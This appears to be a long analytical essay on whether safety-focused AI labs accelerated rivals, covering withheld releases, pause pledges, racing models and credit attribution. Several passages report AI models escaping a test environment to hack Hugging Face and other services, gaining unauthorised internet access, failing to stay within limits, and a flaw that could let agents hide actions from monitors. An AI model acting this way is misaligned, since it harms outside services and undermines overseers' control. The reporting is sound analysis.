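Concern about safety played a much smaller part in the founding of Thinking Machines Lab. Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and launched the start-up in February 2025 to make AI easier to understand and customise. Verdict describes her departure as amicable, though the timing led people to wonder whether she disagreed with changes at OpenAI. Ambition was her most likely motive, and there is little public evidence of a dispute.

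Murati took about 20 former OpenAI employees to her new company, mostly from capability and product work. Her chief scientist, John Schulman, was a leading researcher at OpenAI who left for Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, then joined Murati's company about six months later.

Renbarger and Weber reported that two of Murati's cofounders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 along with the researcher Sam Schoenholz. OpenAI had lost their work for a little over a year, but they came back having run a competing research programme. Another cofounder, Andrew Tulloch, had already gone to Meta, and by June Zoph was leaving OpenAI again.

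More researchers left to found companies in 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *Wielka ucieczka z Big Tech. Start-upy przejmują najlepsze mózgi AI* reports that former staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had started dozens of AI companies within a year. Several want to try methods that the large labs neglect. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning rather than language models. In the short run, these departures take experienced people away from the labs with the most computing power. But if one of the neglected methods works, the large labs can copy it or rehire its inventors.

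## Releases held back or delayed

If launches and demonstrations speed up rivals, holding a model back should avoid that speedup. Safety-focused labs have held back or delayed models several times since 2019, and these cases offer a rough test of the idea.

The test can fail for reasons that have little to do with racing. Another company may soon release something similar, in which case the delay lasts only until then. The lab may also announce what its model can do without selling it. Customers then can't switch to the model and rivals can't train on its answers, but rivals can still conclude that such a model is worth building.

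### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version less than a tenth of that size. It feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

Other developers could build similar models without waiting, because OpenAI had published a paper on how GPT-2 worked. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced the model. That month two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put a copy of the same size online after using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Nvidia announced a model with 8.3 billion parameters in August, and Google published one with 11 billion in October.

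The delay therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months, and it probably did not slow Google or Nvidia. It also did not stop GPT-2 from attracting money. Before the full model was released, a demonstration of GPT-2 helped persuade Bill Gates that Microsoft should invest in OpenAI.

Some developers copied OpenAI's caution. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version of OpenAI's model in June and decided not to publish it. The Allen Institute for AI and the start-up Hugging Face released models in stages.

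### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic held back the first version of Claude from the spring of 2022 to March 2023. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, it did not publicise the model, so rivals had little to react to.

Anthropic did not launch Claude in May 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT first. If Anthropic had launched then, and Claude had become as popular as ChatGPT later did, Google might have declared its code red about six months earlier. Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed Google by six months at most, and probably by less, because Anthropic was little known and Claude might not have become a hit.

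Even near-secrecy did not rule out provoking a rival, if Mallaby is right about the false rumour that hurried ChatGPT's release.

### What Anthropic had promised before Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 and advertised its largest version as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Some people in the AI safety community thought this broke a promise.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had invested in Anthropic, said Amodei had given him the impression of a commitment to "not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern remembered something similar from a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but sell only its second-best ones, and would wait for another company to move first. Gwern thought the first two generations of Claude fitted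 that policy, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

Nobody in the debate produced a public statement of such a commitment, although some had heard of it many times. An Anthropic researcher said that, before joining, he had understood the strategy as a looser intention to think carefully about when to release models. In his view, the company's only explicit commitments were in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of more capable models to safeguards and does not require Anthropic to stay behind its competitors. Another participant thought Anthropic had originally meant not to push the frontier forward but changed its mind around the time of ChatGPT.

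Moskovitz and Gwern were recalling separate conversations, so Amodei probably did describe such an intention to people outside the company. Describing an intention is weaker than making a promise, but critics fairly complained that Anthropic gained goodwill from the impression and did not correct it.

It is also unclear how far Claude 3 advanced the frontier. Anthropic compared it with older GPT-4 scores and acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version of GPT-4 did somewhat better. Users praised Claude 3's coding and writing, but many thought it only slightly better than GPT-4 overall.

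### Whether Claude 3 hurried OpenAI

Logan Riggs, an AI safety researcher, argued that Anthropic's release of Claude 3 was unlikely to make OpenAI launch its next model sooner. OpenAI would need a model better than Claude 3, so it could hardly save time on training. It could cut safety testing or user trials, but Claude 3 was not far enough ahead to force it to. He thought the pressure would have been much greater if Anthropic had matched the model OpenAI was planning for early 2025.

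Riggs also considered whether OpenAI might guess Anthropic's methods from what Claude 3 could do. He doubted that the model contained anything OpenAI did not already know, and Google had published results for its Gemini Ultra model first. In his worst case, leaked ideas would bring powerful AI forward by about three months.

Other observers expected Claude 3 to pressure OpenAI to release GPT-5 quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks later, but GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025, 17 months after Claude 3. This timing fits Riggs's prediction better, though it can't show what OpenAI would have done without Claude 3.

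OpenAI raised far more money after the release of Claude 3 than before it, which is evidence against a suggestion that the release might have slowed OpenAI. The suggestion came from a commenter on the dispute, who reasoned that investors expect lower profits and split their money once several companies have similar models.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic made a clearer promise of restraint in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, committing to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards were not ready for them.

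In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

That reasoning depends on how rivals respond when one lab pauses. If they slow down too, the pause gives everyone more time. If they carry on, the lab loses its place at the frontier, and the pause delays dangerous systems only if that lab would have built them first.

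### How much rivals slow in Gan's model

Gan estimates the response with a model of three racing labs that each spend half their compute on capability research. He puts the chance of a catastrophe at that level of spending at 75%, which he takes from a scenario rather than from data. The table shows what happens if one lab cuts its research and the other two adjust. The rivals' delay follows from his formula for the length of the takeoff period.

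| Restrained lab's research (% of compute) | Rivals' research (% of compute) | Rivals' delay (months) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three labs made the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 0.5 | 68% | 52% |
| 5 | 44 | 0.7 | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06 | 35 | 2.1 | 57% | 6% |

Even if one lab almost stops, its rivals finish only about two months later. When one lab makes a cut alone, risk falls by 27% to 30% as much as it would if all three had to make the same cut. Most of that reduction comes from the restrained lab's own research becoming less dangerous. In the bottom row, the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, and it would still fall by about 14 points if the rivals did not slow at all.

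The rivals slow slightly because they have more to lose. Suppose each lab's ordinary business is worth 1 and the prize for commercial leadership is worth 3. With three evenly matched labs, each can expect 1 + 3/3 = 2. A month's head start raises a lab's chance of the prize by about 1.7 percentage points, a gain of 0.05, or 2.5% of what it already expects. If one lab drops out, each of the other two can expect 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. A month's head start is then worth about 0.056, or 2.25% of what each already expects. Going faster therefore gains a lab slightly less relative to what it already expects, all of which a catastrophe would still destroy.

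A smaller prize reverses the result. If the prize is worth only half as much as a lab's ordinary business, a competitor's exit raises the gain from a month's head start from 0.71% to 0.75%, so the remaining labs speed up slightly. Gan finds that when one of N labs makes a small cut, its rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times a lab's ordinary business, which is three times for three labs and eight times for four. Modest restraint by one lab is therefore more likely to speed up the others when the market has more competitors.

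### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports two results from before the public release. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

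Landolt and colleagues' game shows why such a delay can be worthwhile even if no rival slows down. A defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Suppose everyone's AI gives them a 50% chance of completing a step in each round, except for shipping, which always works. The defender needs seven rounds on average and the attacker four. If a better model makes every step certain for both, the defender needs four rounds and the attacker two, so the attacker still finishes first. If only defenders have the new model, both sides need four rounds on average, so the attacker is no longer faster.

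The game has only one AI lab. In reality, defenders lose their advantage once a competitor releases an equally capable model to everyone, so the delay can last only about as long as the lab's lead.

Rivals reacted to Mythos Preview even though most of their customers could not buy it. A week after the announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model for approved security researchers. OpenAI could not have developed a new capability in a week, but it may have launched the model earlier in response. Google's Sergey Brin urged DeepMind to move faster that same month. By holding the model back, Anthropic kept Google's customers from using it instead of Gemini, but Google's managers could still read about what it had done.

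By September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it classed as its first model with critical cyber capabilities, and Google had a cyber version of its Gemini Flash model. Both companies were already working on cyber capabilities, so Mythos may not have caused either release. OpenAI did restrict Astra's strongest cyber tools to a small group, much as Anthropic had restricted Mythos.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay would have shortened that lead by four months if rivals had kept working at full speed, and by less if they had slowed down. Amodei's phrase is too vague to show which happened, and he had an interest in making the sacrifice sound large.

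### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 followed security failures. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The table includes Anthropic's later delay for comparison.

| Company | When | What it stopped | For how long |
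|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Announced 31 August | Its riskier reinforcement learning tasks and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
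| Anthropic | November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued to train and evaluate smaller models during the August pause. OpenAI said its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

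OpenAI's September pause in training began when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training restarted 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, a competitor that wanted to slow down for as long as OpenAI did would have had to guess whether the pause was still on.

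Rivals showed little sign of joining in. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, but implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

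Google must have been training at least the earliest of these models before OpenAI's September pause, so their release dates are not evidence that Google sped up to take advantage, only that it did not hold finished models back. Anthropic also kept launching products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Any effect of these short pauses on rivals' capabilities would be hard to detect, because a two-week pause gives a competitor almost no time to change its plans.

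### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced a longer delay on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

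Smaller research projects continued, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Separately, Anthropic put off the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying such setbacks had caused "costly delays".

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind and does not slow down, a six-week delay halves Anthropic's lead. Amodei also put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States would probably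 need an agreement with China.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains each new frontier model. During that time it can use the model for safety work, but not for research on making later models more capable. If a new model made that research 10% faster, Anthropic would lose about 1.4 days of progress by waiting. If the model doubled the speed of research, Anthropic would lose 14 days. The rule therefore slows Anthropic very little until AI does a large part of the research. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

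Outsiders can't check the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so it probably did postpone something. But in Gan's model, rivals slow down because they know how much research the restrained lab is doing. A real competitor that doubts the delay has less reason to respond to it.

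Despite the delay, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when trading opened that day, although index funds also had to buy them because a major index was adding the company. If other developers conclude that investors will tolerate a delay, they may be more willing to delay their own models, but by early December it was too soon to tell whether they would.

### Safety practices that rivals copied

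A safety-focused lab can also slow its rivals by giving them rules to imitate. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three set capability levels at which the developer must add safeguards or withhold a model.

Riggs doubted that OpenAI would have written such a policy without Anthropic. However, the idea came largely from the evaluation group now called METR, which could have persuaded another company to go first. Governments were also asking for such policies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them.

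Outside evaluation may be spreading in the same way. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR and Redwood Research had already tested OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review, The Straits Times reports. They found a weakness that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Anthropic's example may therefore have mainly widened the access that OpenAI already gave outside evaluators.

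Amodei argues that recruitment also helps spread safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the same competition encourages companies to race.

Companies can copy weaker rules too. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional on its competitors. If each company's safeguards depend on what the others do, one careless developer can give all of them a reason to lower their standards.

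## Adding the channels into one estimate

A safety-focused lab can speed up a rival with a launch or a demonstration, and slow it down by hiring its researchers or buying scarce chips. Adding up separate estimates for each channel won't give the overall effect, because the channels depend on each other. For example, Google saw ChatGPT both as proof that people wanted chatbots and as a threat to its search business. The proof of demand and the threat together caused the investment boom that followed.

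### Why simple addition fails

Suppose a rival would train a model in month 26 if a safety-focused lab did nothing. The lab's product launch alone would bring the model forward by 1 month, and its demonstration alone by 2. Together they would bring it forward by 5 months, to month 21. They reinforce each other because the rival commits its money only once it believes both that the method works and that customers will pay.

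Adding the separate effects gives 1 + 2 = 3 months, which is too low, since the rival gained 5. Another approach is to imagine history without each event in turn. Without the launch, the rival would have gained 2 months, so the launch seems to account for 3. Without the demonstration, it would have gained 1, so the demonstration seems to account for 4. These add up to 7 months, which is too high. The rival gained 2 of its 5 months only because both events happened, and this method counts those 2 months twice.

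The economist Lloyd Shapley published a solution to this kind of problem in 1953. His method starts from a world with neither event, adds the events one at a time, and credits each with the months that appear when it is added. It then does the same in every other possible order and averages each event's credits.

| Order | Months credited to the launch | Months credited to the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
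| Launch, then demonstration | 1 | 4 |
| Demonstration, then launch | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 3 |

The averages add up to the full 5 months. The method also works when channels overlap instead of reinforcing each other. Suppose the launch alone were worth 4 months, the demonstration alone 3, and both together still 5. Adding the separate effects would give 7, and adding the months lost by removing each in turn would give 2 + 1 = 3. Averaging gives 3 for the launch and 2 for the demonstration, which again add up to 5.

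An average share divides credit but does not predict what would happen if the lab behaved differently. In the first example, a lab that will launch its product anyway and is deciding whether to hold back the demonstration should use 4 months, because the rival would finish that much later without the demonstration. Someone asking whether the lab should have done either should use 5 months.

Averaging requires a figure for every combination of channels. Two channels have four combinations, counting the one with neither, but seven have 128, and nobody has evidence for most of those. It is more practical to treat events that happened together as one. ChatGPT was a launch and a demonstration on the same day, so there is little point in separating them. The investment that followed is also part of the same event if the estimate of ChatGPT's effect already includes what rivals did with the money.

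### When another firm would have done the same

If another firm would have given an equally convincing demonstration d months later, the pull-forward is at most d months. In the example, if d is 3, the demonstration can't have brought the rival's model forward by more than 3 months, even though removing it seemed to delay the model by 4.

This cap has to apply to the combined effect of everything the other firm would have replaced. If that firm would also have launched a similar product 3 months later, the rival would have trained its model by month 24, and the total pull-forward falls from 5 months to 3. Capping each share separately would leave the total at 5 months, because the averages of 2 and 3 are each within the 3-month limit.

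Nobody knows d exactly, and using a single best guess can make the estimate too high. Suppose a demonstration would bring a rival forward by 6 months if nobody else could have given it. If d is equally likely to be 2 or 12 months, the pull-forward is equally likely to be 2 or 6 months, which averages 4. Using the average d of 7 months would instead give a pull-forward of 6 months.

The date when a second company did the same thing is also a poor guide to d, because the second company may have copied the first. DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1. If DeepSeek was already working on the idea, d may be about four months, but d is longer if o1 persuaded DeepSeek to start or hurry.

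### Gains that disappear later

A rival that gains months on one model can lose them on the next. Suppose it needs six months of research after its first model before it can train a second, and the second also needs a data centre that will open in month 29.

Without the lab, the rival finishes its first model in month 24 and its research in month 30, when the data centre is already open. With the lab, it finishes the first model in month 21 and the research in month 27, but must wait until month 29 for the data centre, so the pull-forward shrinks from 3 months to 1. If the data centre opened in month 31, the pull-forward would be zero, because the rival would have to wait for it either way.

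The gain lasts if early success also leads rivals to order data centres sooner. If they order computing capacity as far ahead as Anthropic does, a demonstration may have little effect on their capacity in the following year but a large effect after that.

Some people at OpenAI made a related argument in its early years, known as the "hardware overhang". If developers wait to scale up while chips get cheaper, progress will be much faster once someone starts. Christiano has written that he thinks this effect was real.

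Suppose OpenAI began scaling in 2019 and reached some level of capability six years later, in 2025. Suppose also that without OpenAI, someone else would have started in 2022. At the same speed, they would have reached that level in 2028, so OpenAI would have brought it forward by three years. If cheaper chips let them work 50% faster, they would have reached it in 2026, a difference of one year. At double the speed, they would have reached it in 2025, and OpenAI would have made no difference to the date.

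A critic of Anthropic objected in a 2025 forum post that demand for chips makes manufacturers expand. Microsoft built data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia raised production. Without that demand, a developer starting in 2022 would have found fewer chips, at higher prices, and would have caught up more slowly. This objection is a good one for recent years, when AI developers have been the main buyers of the best chips, but it is weaker for the years before 2020, when much of the demand came from video games and other computing.

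### Effects that slow rivals down

Hiring a rival's staff, using chips it wanted and discouraging it from competing all count as negatives in the estimate. They can't always be subtracted at the end, because how much they slow the rival depends on what is limiting its progress.

Suppose the lab also hires some of the rival's researchers and takes delivery of equipment the rival needed. The first delays the second model's research by half a month, and the second delays the rival's data centre by half a month. The research is now ready in month 27.5 and the data centre in month 29.5. Without the lab, the model would have been ready in month 30, so the pull-forward is half a month. Losing researchers doesn't change the date, because the rival has to wait for the data centre anyway.

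Rivals that leave the market should be counted separately from those that stay. If a company would have reached a capability in month 30 but quits first, it has no actual date to compare with month 30, and including it in an average would mean inventing one. It is better to report how many rivals left and, separately, how many months the remaining ones gained or lost.

Anthropic has also supported limits on exporting advanced chips. These limits slow Chinese developers. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei wrote that he opposed large training clusters in the Middle East and sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China because handing the AI supply chain to authoritarian governments was dangerous.

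If export controls put a Chinese developer ten months behind, and Anthropic's support accounts for 5% of that delay, Anthropic has slowed that developer by half a month. Both figures are invented, and Anthropic's real share could be close to zero. The United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, before Anthropic had a product on sale. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government would let it sell the H20 in China again, despite opposition from Anthropic and others. Export controls may also encourage Chinese companies to develop better chips of their own, which would reduce the delay over time.

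Each rival needs its own total, because slowing a Chinese developer does not cancel out speeding up OpenAI. If Anthropic speeds up OpenAI by one month and slows Zhipu by one month, the average effect is zero, but the most advanced model in the world still arrives a month earlier.

### Critics who think the effect was years

The 2025 forum post makes one of the most detailed cases against Anthropic's founders, calling them "moderate accelerationists". It focuses on eight people who worked together at OpenAI and went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic. Its author says it is not a balanced analysis, and guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

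The argument relies heavily on Hao's conclusion that nobody else would pay for scaling before ChatGPT. The post also argues that without the GPT-2 model that Amodei's team helped scale up, Microsoft might not have invested in OpenAI, which then might not have had the computing power for GPT-3.

This chain makes the estimate for OpenAI more plausible, but it does not show that Amodei's group was responsible for the whole speedup. The post acknowledges that Sutskever officially directed the scaling work and that other managers supported it. Suppose OpenAI brought ChatGPT forward by 36 months, and Altman's fundraising, Amodei's team and Microsoft's chips were all indispensable. Removing any one of them would lose all 36 months, so adding up their separate effects would give 108 months. Averaging each one's added effect over every order in which the three could be introduced gives each 12 months.

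The "few years" figure is also about a product, and the post includes no calculation. Google already had a chatbot that it was holding back, so much of the gain may have come from releasing existing capabilities earlier.

Some critics have suggested even larger effects. In another online discussion, one participant understood a critic of the labs to believe that ideas from the AI safety community had brought AI forward by perhaps more than a decade. This is a second-hand impression and should carry very little weight.

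Other critics judge Anthropic's founding separately from what it does now. One critic thought that Amodei's work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic had probably brought powerful AI much closer, but that Anthropic's later work on automating AI research had brought it only a little closer. The critic's reasoning was that other frontier labs existed by then, and that Anthropic mainly gave OpenAI another reason to release products with less care.

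### Defenders who think the effect was modest

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, considered what would happen if everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies, a much larger change than removing one company. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he said he expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down".

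Karnofsky reasoned that other companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He thought progress would slow mainly because some capable people would have stopped working on AI, and he doubted that the remaining companies would feel less need to race. He also thought that if Anthropic alone announced a slowdown, its competitors would welcome the news and find it easier to recruit.

Karnofsky thought the same withdrawal ten years earlier would have slowed AI more, though still only moderately. Safety-minded researchers were often the first to notice what AI could do, but he thought others were not far behind. This is his main disagreement with the critic who wrote the forum post. Karnofsky imagines removing concerned people from every lab, which should have a larger effect than removing only OpenAI's safety-minded researchers, yet he expects a smaller effect than the critic does.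 He must therefore believe that d was short, while the critic believes it was several years.

Karnofsky gave no number of months. He told the interviewer that he was not neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president. He argued that a delay ten years ago would have been worth less, because people were doing little with the time. That argument could hold whether the delay was three months or three years.

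Carlsmith supports Anthropic overall but accepts part of the critics' account. He wrote in a footnote that Anthropic's researchers had played "a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities in the past", and gave Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example. He supports Anthropic because he thinks a frontier lab can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as studying alarming behaviour in the most advanced models and publishing the results. He could therefore agree with a critic about the number of months of acceleration and still disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

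*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* takes a similar position by imagining a history in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, never spoke to Hassabis or Altman. It accepts that DeepMind, OpenAI and the early focus on safety sped up AI, but argues that they had other effects too. It acknowledges that a fictional history is weak evidence. It is useful mainly as a reminder that without these labs, AI companies might also have had nobody inside them who worried about safety.

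Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "probably" gained the world a few months by not releasing Claude in 2022. He said the company had feared setting off an arms race. The figure is plausible, since ChatGPT came out about half a year after Anthropic trained Claude. But if he is right, launching a popular chatbot could speed up rivals by a few months, so Amodei can't easily take credit for waiting while denying that launches have this effect.

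### The 2026 debate about a world without Anthropic

In a 2026 online discussion, one participant thought that OpenAI taking over Anthropic by force would not make the world safer, because other companies would keep racing and the participant trusted OpenAI's leaders less than Anthropic's. But the participant expected the race to ease substantially if Google's parent company took over both OpenAI and Anthropic. In retrospect, the participant thought founding Anthropic was a good choice and founding OpenAI was a bad one.

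On this view, removing two labs has much more than twice the effect of removing one. Some of those who replied used this against Anthropic, arguing that if the race would end only when two companies had dropped out, a world without Anthropic would need only one more to do so. One added that a company in an even two-way race has a one-in-two chance of winning, compared with one in three in an even three-way race, so it gains more from investing in safety. Others said that xAI and Chinese companies would keep the race going regardless.

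Gan's model can support either side, because in it removing a lab matters a great deal when there are three labs and not at all when there are five. So the argument depends partly on whether companies such as Meta, xAI and Zhipu are close enough to the frontier to be counted among them.

In a separate 2026 exchange, one participant pointed out that critics often compare today's world with one in which no company is building frontier models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably still be building them if Anthropic didn't exist. The participant wanted critics to weigh how much Anthropic had sped up AI against how much it had improved testing and policy, and was unsure of the result. That is a fair way to judge Anthropic, but not safety-focused labs as a group, because that group includes OpenAI and DeepMind.

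### Estimates and guesses

None of these judgments comes from a method that someone else could repeat and check. The table includes the earlier exchange between Christiano and Habryka because they at least tried to relate their figures to AI investment.

| Source | Change considered | Claimed effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 forum post | No OpenAI | ChatGPT-like product at least a few years later | Guess, based on reported events |
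| Habryka | No release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI 8–16 weeks later | Rough estimate from guessed investment figures |
| Christiano | No release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI 1–4 weeks later | Rough estimate |
| Amodei, in Tech Newsday | Claude held back in 2022 | Race began a few months later | Guess by an interested party |
| Karnofsky, on 80,000 Hours | No safety-concerned people at AI companies | Slight slowdown now, moderate ten years ago | Judgment without a figure |
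| Carlsmith | No Anthropic | No figure for speed | Judgment about overall benefit |

The three-month figure in Riggs's *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* does not belong in the table, because he was asking what OpenAI would have to cut if it released a model three months earlier.

The gap between the largest and smallest figures overstates the disagreement, because the figures measure different things. Christiano estimated the effect of one product release on the date of powerful AI, which may still be years away. The forum post estimates the effect of a whole company on the date of a chatbot. Someone could believe that OpenAI brought chatbots forward by three years, that releasing ChatGPT accounted for only six months of this, and that chip shortages will have reduced those six months to a few weeks by the time powerful AI arrives.

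### Whether progress was inevitable anyway

Anyone who argues that a lab had little effect has to show that someone else would have done the same thing soon. People who worked at these labs often reply that somebody would have built such models anyway, but that could be true even if the labs sped things up by years. If large language models were certain to arrive by 2026 but arrived in 2022 because of OpenAI, OpenAI brought them forward by up to four years.

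Google's chatbots and Baidu's power laws are some evidence that others were close. The ambition to build thinking machines was much older than any of these labs, and a famous chess victory or a film about robots could have inspired other founders. But an idea can be widely known for years without anyone funding it, as Baidu's neglect of its own forecasts shows. Many researchers were interested in training models to reason at length before o1, but it took OpenAI's results to draw large resources to the method.

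The inevitability argument is much stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. By the time Anthropic sold its first product, ChatGPT was already on the market and Google was reacting to it.

The argument can also hold for each lab individually but not for all of them together. Suppose that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could each have persuaded the rest of the industry to scale up, and that with none of them this would have happened 24 months later. Removing one lab causes no delay, because the other two remain, so each lab can truthfully say that it made no difference. Together, though, they sped up the industry by 24 months. Averaging each lab's effect over every order in which the three could be removed attributes 8 months to each.

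Both sides tend to apply the argument selectively. The forum post says it is doubtful that anyone else would soon have scaled up language models, but that any company would have trained its chatbot to behave acceptably, because customers and regulators would have demanded it. Defenders often say that rivals would have made the same capability advances anyway, but treat the lab's safety work as hard to replace. Either combination could be right, but a lab's safety work needs its own estimate of d, just as its launches and demonstrations do.

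### The evidence for each channel

Few of the documented cases include a measurement in months. In the table, "strong" means direct evidence, such as internal documents, connects the lab to the rival's response; "moderate" means the evidence is good but another explanation is plausible; and "weak" means the effect is mostly inferred.

| Channel | Best-documented case | What was measured | Direction for rivals | Strength of evidence |
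|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product launches | OpenAI's refocus after Anthropic's success in coding, 2026 | Products cut and computing power moved | Faster in coding, slower elsewhere | Strong for the reaction, weak for months |
| Demonstrations | Google's code red after ChatGPT | Staff reassigned, reviews shortened, AI groups merged | Faster | Strong for the reaction, weak for months |
| Published research | OpenAI's scaling laws and DeepMind's correction | Size and training data of rivals' later models | Faster | Moderate |
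| Copying | Chinese developers' use of Claude | Requests to Claude, and the style of Kimi K3 | Faster, mainly for followers | Moderate for copying, weak for months |
| Investment | OpenAI's stalled round during Anthropic's listing | Shortfall of up to $15 billion | Slower for OpenAI, unclear for others | Weak |
| Cloud deals | Anthropic's orders during the chip shortage | Capacity ordered and suppliers' delays | Slower at first, possibly faster later | Moderate for the shortage, weak for months |
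| Movement of people | Researchers leaving DeepMind for Anthropic | Share of leavers and their specialisms | Slower for DeepMind | Moderate |
| New labs | OpenAI's founding as an alternative to Google | Founders' private emails | Faster, by adding a competitor | Strong for the motive, weak for months |
| Withheld releases | Claude in 2022 | Time between training and ChatGPT's release | Slower, by six months at most | Weak |
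| Shared safety rules | Policies that followed Anthropic's in 2023 and 2024 | Dates and contents of the policies | Slower if rivals keep to them | Moderate for imitation, weak for months |
| Export-control advocacy | Anthropic's opposition to chip sales to China | Nothing beyond its public position | Slower for Chinese developers | Weak |
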